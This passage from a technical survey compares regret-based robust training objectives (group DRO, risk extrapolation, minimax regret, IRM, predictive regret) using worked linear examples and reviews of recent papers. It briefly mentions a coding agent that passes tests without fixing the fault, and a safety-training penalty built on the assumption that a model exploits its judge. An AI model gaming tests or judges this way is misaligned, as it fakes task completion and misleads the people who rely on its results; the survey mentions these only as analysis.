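*SPADE* (2026) uses a language model to design whole environments, such as small games, and estimates regret without a separate antagonist. The designer also writes a short hint for each environment. The regret estimate, which is also the designer's reward, is the solver's average return with the hint minus its average return without it. If the solver scores 0.8 with the hint and 0.3 without, the estimated regret is 0.5. The difference is near zero when an environment is already easy or is impossible even with the hint.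 The estimate depends on the quality of the hints, and with smaller models, misleading hints sometimes made it negative.

*Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses regret to choose among existing data sources. In one comparison, its sampling method had the highest accuracy on the worst source for both models, though another sampler had higher average accuracy. On the worst source, it was also competitive with or better than a method that measures excess loss by training a specialist model for each source, and it doesn't require that training.

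These methods use regret to find tasks or data from which a model can still learn. Regret could keep a language-model agent on the intended goal only if the reward distinguished that goal from its proxies. For example, if passing the tests earns the reward, a coding agent that has learned to pass them without fixing the fault gets full reward with or without a hint. Its estimated regret is then zero, so the adversary gains nothing by selecting that task.

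## How do the two objectives choose differently on the same problem?

Risk extrapolation and minimax regret each change one part of group DRO, so a single formula covers all three:

$$\min_f\ \max_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\ \sum_e\lambda_e\big(R_e(f)-b_e\big).$$

The set $\Lambda$ contains the allowed weights, which sum to one. Each environment $e$ has a baseline $b_e$, a number that does not depend on the model.

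| Objective | Weights | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | zero or more | 0 |
| MM-REx | at least $\lambda_{\min}$, which is negative | 0 |
| Minimax regret | zero or more | lowest attainable risk |

Only differences between baselines matter, because the weights sum to one. Like MM-REx, V-REx requires equal risks in the limit, though it does not fit the formula exactly.

*Robust Learning in Heterogeneous Contexts* (2021) subtracts the lowest attainable risk in each context, but takes the worst case over a confidence set of weights instead of over all mixtures.

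### When the effect becomes noisier

The difference between the objectives shows up in the three-variable model with one cause and one effect. Let all coefficients be 1, so that $Y=X_1+N_Y$ and $X_2=Y+N_2$, and let $X_1$ have variance 1. Consider the predictors

$$\hat Y=(1-\beta)X_1+\beta X_2.$$

This form loses nothing, because for any weight $\beta$ on the effect, $1-\beta$ is the best weight on the cause in every environment. The causal predictor has $\beta=0$ and the anti-causal one has $\beta=1$. The risk formula in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* then reduces to

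$$R_e(\beta)=(1-\beta)^2\sigma_Y^2+\beta^2\sigma_2^2.$$

The numbers below do not come from any paper. They follow from this formula by direct calculation.

Suppose the label noise has variance 1 in both training environments, while the noise in $X_2$ has variance 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The risks are $(1-\beta)^2+\beta^2$ and $(1-\beta)^2+4\beta^2$, which are equal only at $\beta=0$. The second is never lower than the first, so group DRO minimises the second alone, which gives $\beta=0.2$. Minimax regret first subtracts each environment's lowest attainable risk, which is 0.5 (at $\beta=0.5$) in the first and 0.8 (at $\beta=0.2$) in the second. The larger regret is smallest where the two are equal, which requires $3\beta^2=0.3$, so $\beta\approx0.32$.

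| Rule | $\beta$ | Risk at $X_2$ noise 1 | Risk at $X_2$ noise 4 | Risk at $X_2$ noise 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal risks | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimax regret | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 2.97 |
| Group DRO | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1.64 |

In the training environments, the causal predictor has the highest risk of the three. Its risk falls below that of the minimax-regret model once the noise in $X_2$ exceeds 5.3, and below that of group DRO's model once the noise exceeds 9. At 25, the minimax-regret model has the highest risk of the three, and it also does worse than ERM. If the environments were equally large, ERM would pick $\beta=0.29$ and have a risk of 2.55 at that noise level. Minimax regret picks a larger $\beta$ because a model that makes little use of $X_2$ has a high regret in the environment where $X_2$ is fairly precise.

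The last column equals eight times the risk at noise 4 minus seven times the risk at noise 1, so the new environment is one that MM-REx covers with $\lambda_{\min}=-7$. In general MM-REx picks

$$\beta=\frac{1}{5+3|\lambda_{\min}|}.$$

At $\lambda_{\min}=-7$ that is 1/26, which is exactly the best predictor for a noise of 25. Making the risks equal is the most cautious choice, suited to a developer who can't put any limit on the shift.

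The label noise is the same everywhere in this case, so subtracting it would make no difference. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* uses the same fact in a proof about linear models, where the risks are equal exactly when the excess risks over the causal predictor are equal.

### When the label becomes noisier

Now let the noise in $X_2$ have variance 1 in both environments, and let the label noise have variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. The risks are $(1-\beta)^2+\beta^2$ and $4(1-\beta)^2+\beta^2$, which are the risks from the previous problem with $\beta$ and $1-\beta$ exchanged. Equalizing the risks therefore gives $\beta=1$, minimax regret gives 0.68 and group DRO gives 0.8, and none of these is the causal predictor.

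Whether that is a mistake depends on what changes next. If the label noise rises to 25, the risks are again 1 for the equal-risk predictor, 1.64 for group DRO and 2.97 for minimax regret, while the causal predictor has a risk of 25. Risk extrapolation has again protected against a larger version of the shift in the training data. If instead the label noise returns to 1 and the noise in $X_2$ rises to 25, the equal-risk predictor has a risk of 25, group DRO 16.0 and minimax regret 11.8, compared with 1 for the causal predictor. Minimax regret does best of the three here only because it relies on $X_2$ a little less.

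Minimax regret does not select the causal predictor, even though it is supposed to remove differences in noise, because it compares each risk with the lowest attainable in that environment. In the noisier environment the label noise has variance 4, but the lowest attainable risk is only 0.8, because $X_2$ contains the label noise and a model that uses $X_2$ can predict most of it. The causal predictor therefore has regrets of 0.5 and 3.2.

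Regret thus removes only the noise that no model in the comparator class can predict. If some models in that class use a spurious feature that works well in training, regret is measured against them. Minimax regret still limits the loss on mixtures of the training environments, as Freni and colleagues proved, but it does not favour features that stay reliable outside those mixtures.

The same applies when there is no label to predict. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) looks for a few directions that summarise data from several domains. Comparing a shared summary with the best one for each domain cancels differences in noise between domains, but "best" still means best on the data already seen.

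### Negative weights on regrets

Each objective fixes a different weakness of group DRO, so a natural next step is to combine both changes. The two ways to do this behave very differently.

The direct way treats each signed mixture as a new distribution and measures regret there:

$$\sum_e\lambda_eR_e(f)-\inf_{f'}\sum_e\lambda_eR_e(f').$$

This can fail because the weighted sum may have no minimum. In the case where the effect becomes noisier, weights of 2 and −1 give

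$$2R_1-R_2=(1-\beta)^2-2\beta^2=1-2\beta-\beta^2,$$

which falls without limit as $\beta$ grows. It would be the risk in an environment where the noise in $X_2$ had a variance of −2. Every model then has infinite regret, so the objective cannot rank them. The strongly convex risks that Rosenfeld and colleagues used in their impossibility proof have the same problem. Restricting $\beta$ to the range from −10 to 10 would make the baseline finite, but its value of −119 would come entirely from the arbitrary limit of 10.

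The safer way computes each environment's regret first and only then applies the negative weights. Write $g_e$ for the regret in environment $e$. The algebra behind MM-REx gives

$$g_{\max}+|\lambda_{\min}|\sum_e(g_{\max}-g_e).$$

This is finite for every model with finite risks, and it is never negative.

With two environments and convex risks, however, the negative weights have no effect. Suppose the minimax-regret model had a higher regret in the first environment than in the second. Its regret in the first would be positive, so a small step towards the best model for that environment would lower the worst regret, which is impossible because the model already minimizes it. The two regrets must therefore be equal. The penalty is then zero for that model, and no other model can score lower, whatever $\lambda_{\min}$ is. The answers in the two cases remain 0.32 and 0.68, and a very large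 penalty on the variance of the regrets gives the same values.

With three environments, a negative $\lambda_{\min}$ can change the answer, sometimes for the worse. Suppose two inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the best coefficient vectors in the three environments are $(-2,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Minimax regret picks $(0,0)$, with regrets of 4, 4 and 1. With $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, the choice becomes $(0,-1)$, with regrets of 5, 5 and 4. Every environment does worse, as happened with equal risks, but here noise does not cause the differences between environments.

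Negative weights also magnify errors in the baselines. With weights of 8 and −7, an error of 0.01 in one baseline changes the weighted sum by 0.07 or 0.08.

### IRM as a limit on regret

Using the causal predictor's risk as the baseline $b_e$ would solve both cases. When the label noise varies, the baselines would be 1 and 4. The worst-case choice over mixtures alone would still be $\beta=0.5$, because a model can gain by beating the baseline. With negative weights of −1/3 or lower, the choice is exactly $\beta=0$. The obstacle is again that estimating these baselines requires the causal predictor.

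IRM avoids this obstacle by changing the comparator. Agarwal and Zhang point out that one can read IRM as a limit on regret:

$$\min_f\ R_{\text{pooled}}(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_e(f)-\min_{f'}R_e(f')\le\epsilon\ \text{ for every }e.$$

If $f'$ can be any model, this limit does not help. When the effect becomes noisier, no predictor satisfies the limit for $\epsilon$ below 0.068. At $\epsilon=0.1$, it allows values of $\beta$ from 0.28 to 0.34, including the ERM solution of 0.29.

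In IRM, though, the competing models must use the same representation. Jin, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2020), in *Enforcing Predictive Invariance Across Structured Biomedical Domains*, write this version as a penalty. For a representation $\Phi$ and a predictor $h$ that uses it, they minimise

$$\sum_eR_e(h\circ\Phi)+\sum_e\lambda_e\Big(R_e(h\circ\Phi)-\min_{h'}R_e(h'\circ\Phi)\Big).$$

The $\lambda_e$ are penalty strengths and need not sum to one. If $\Phi$ keeps only $X_1$, the best weight on it is 1 in every environment, so the causal predictor has no regret in either case. If $\Phi$ keeps both inputs, the best $\beta$ differs between environments, so any single predictor has some regret. Searching over linear representations with a strict limit therefore leads to $\beta=0$ in both cases. The search also finds the right baselines, because the lowest risks attainable from $X_1$ alone are 1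 and 4 when the label noise varies.

Agarwal and Zhang add that it is not obvious how to derive a guarantee for new distributions from this form of IRM. Some later work, including by Kamath and colleagues, instead treats IRM as an attempt to minimise worst-case risk.

### Predictive regret

Jin and colleagues go a step further and test whether a predictor works in an environment it was not trained on. For each environment $e$, they train $h_{-e}$ on all the others and $h_e$ on $e$ itself. The *predictive regret* of the representation is

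$$R_e(h_{-e}\circ\Phi)-R_e(h_e\circ\Phi).$$

The method scores both predictors on the same examples from $e$, so the difference is never negative. It adds these differences, multiplied by a penalty weight, to the ordinary training loss. It trains all the predictors together with the representation, which learns to make $h_{-e}$ do nearly as well as $h_e$.

When the effect becomes noisier, a representation with both inputs has predictive regrets of 0.18 and 0.45. Keeping only $X_1$ reduces both regrets to zero but raises the sum of the two risks from 1.43 to 2. Of these two representations, $X_1$ alone scores better on the objective once the penalty weight exceeds 0.91. When the label becomes noisier, ignoring $X_2$ raises the risks far more, so a representation with only $X_2$ scores better than one with only $X_1$ until the penalty weight reaches about 13.8. The method can therefore find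 the causal predictor in both cases, but only if the penalty is strong enough.

Predictive regret can be stricter than IRM. Suppose the label depends only on whether $X_2$ is positive, and two environments differ by a shift in $X_1$. IRM accepts a representation that keeps both inputs, because the classifier that uses only $X_2$ is optimal in both environments. But classifiers that also use $X_1$ may be equally good in the first environment and fail in the second. Since training on the first environment could produce one of these, predictive regret rejects the representation.

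The difference matters when the input reveals the environment. Chemists group molecules by *scaffold*, the core left after removing the side chains, and a model can identify the scaffold from the molecule. A single flexible predictor can therefore apply a different rule to each scaffold and be optimal for all of them. Jin and colleagues prove that IRM's condition then rules out no representation that keeps all the information about the label.

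The main test used QM9, a dataset of 134,000 small molecules with 12 properties to predict. The training molecules had at most seven atoms, and the test molecules had nine. One of the two training environments held the seven-atom molecules. Predictive regret lowered the error on six properties by 7–10%. For one measure of a molecule's energy, its mean absolute error was 60.3, compared with 67.2 for ERM and 67.7 for IRM. Four of the six properties are closely related measures of energy, so the six improvements are not independent.

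One toxicity dataset had 1,600 scaffolds, and three quarters of them had only one molecule, which is too few to train a predictor. An extended version of the method addresses this by altering each molecule's representation to make its scaffold harder to recognise, then measuring predictive regret on the altered version as well. On QM9 it had an average error of 41.7, compared with 52.3 for the best existing method. However, the average mixes different units, and more than half of it comes from one property. On three electronic properties, the extended method did slightly worse than ERM.

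The results on other data were mixed. With two environments, predictive regret did no better than the alternatives on three drug-related classification datasets. The extended version did better on all three, most clearly in predicting activity against HIV, where its ranking score was 0.735 compared with 0.644 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The gains on proteins were smaller. Accuracy in recognising distant evolutionary relatives was 23.8% compared with 22.3%, and the rank correlation for stability was 0.793 compared with 0.770.

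In the fairest comparison, with IRM on the same two environments, predictive regret gave a clear improvement only on QM9. The extended version's larger gains may come as much from the altered representations as from the regret. Jin and colleagues did not compare either version with V-REx or minimax regret.

### Penalising the spread of excess risks

There is a simple argument for applying V-REx's variance penalty to regrets. *ProME* (2026) proves that, with $K$ environments,

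$$\max_eR_e\le\bar R+\sqrt{(K-1)\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}.$$

For risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the bound is 0.315 and the true maximum is 0.3. The bound holds for any list of numbers, so a low average regret with a small variance also guarantees a low maximum regret. But this guarantee covers only the environments in the list.

*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) gives another reason to correct for difficulty. It derives how V-REx affects a model whose weights are still small. The leading term of this effect depends on each environment's null risk, which is the risk of a model that has learned nothing. If a feature lowers the loss faster in environments with a higher null risk, using it narrows the gap between the risks, so the penalty encourages it whether or not it is stable. When the null risks are equal, this term vanishes, and the remaining term discourages features whose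 usefulness varies across environments. Subtracting the null risk would therefore remove one bias, but under squared error the null risk is the variance of the label, which is the baseline that failed in simulations.

No published method seems to penalise the variance of excess risk across environments directly, though several come close. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) starts from the IRM penalty in each environment and either extrapolates it, as MM-REx does with risks, or penalises its variance. Under squared error, IRM's practical penalty is a multiple of the regret against rescaled copies of the same prediction:

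$$\text{penalty}_e=4\,\mathbb E_e[\hat Y^2]\Big(R_e(\hat Y)-\min_sR_e(s\hat Y)\Big).$$

The method therefore compares a kind of excess risk between environments, but with a very small comparator class.

*Model Steering* (2025) works with single examples instead of environments. It subtracts a reference model's loss on each example before applying DRO, partly because the differences can vary less than the losses. According to its theory, if the reference was trained on $m$ examples, a new model from the same family can reach the same accuracy with about $\sqrt m$ examples. If $m$ is a million, that is 1,000, ignoring constants. This improves efficiency on familiar data but does not address spurious features that the reference also uses.

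Two other methods keep the idea of equal risks but change which risks to compare. The safety-training method of Wang and colleagues penalises

$$\sum_{c\ne a}(R_c-R_a)^2,$$

where $a$ is the trusted version of the task and training treats $R_a$ as a constant. If an open-ended version has a lower risk than the trusted one, the penalty *raises* it, on the assumption that the model has found a way to exploit the judge. That is sensible when the two versions are equally hard. If the open-ended version has a higher noise floor, its risk may never reach the target.

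*Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) corrects for differences in the mix of easy and hard inputs. The stable predictor had error rates of 20% and 12% in two hospitals with different mixes of patients. The method weights each patient's loss by how common that kind of patient is in the other hospital, which makes the two weighted risks equal. It does not help when the same kind of patient has noisier labels in one hospital.

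Konti and colleagues combine minimax regret with a shared representation. They group patients by which medical tests they have had, so each group needs its own encoder, but all groups use the same predictor. They prove that using the same predictor does not guarantee a shared representation, because each encoder can map its patients to a separate region. They therefore add a penalty that pulls together the representations of patients with the same outcome, whichever tests they had. The objective is the worst group's excess loss plus this penalty.

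They estimate each baseline by *nested cross-validation*, which chooses a model on one part of a group's data and measures its loss on another. Held-out losses tend to be too high in small groups, so the method lowers each baseline, and lowers it more when the group has fewer patients. On three medical datasets, it reduced the worst group's loss by up to 79% and the excess loss by up to 95%. The gains came when groups differed in their lowest attainable loss or when a group's own data was not enough to train a good model. The shared representation is designed to pool information between groups, and it would keep an unstable feature that predicts the outcome in every group.
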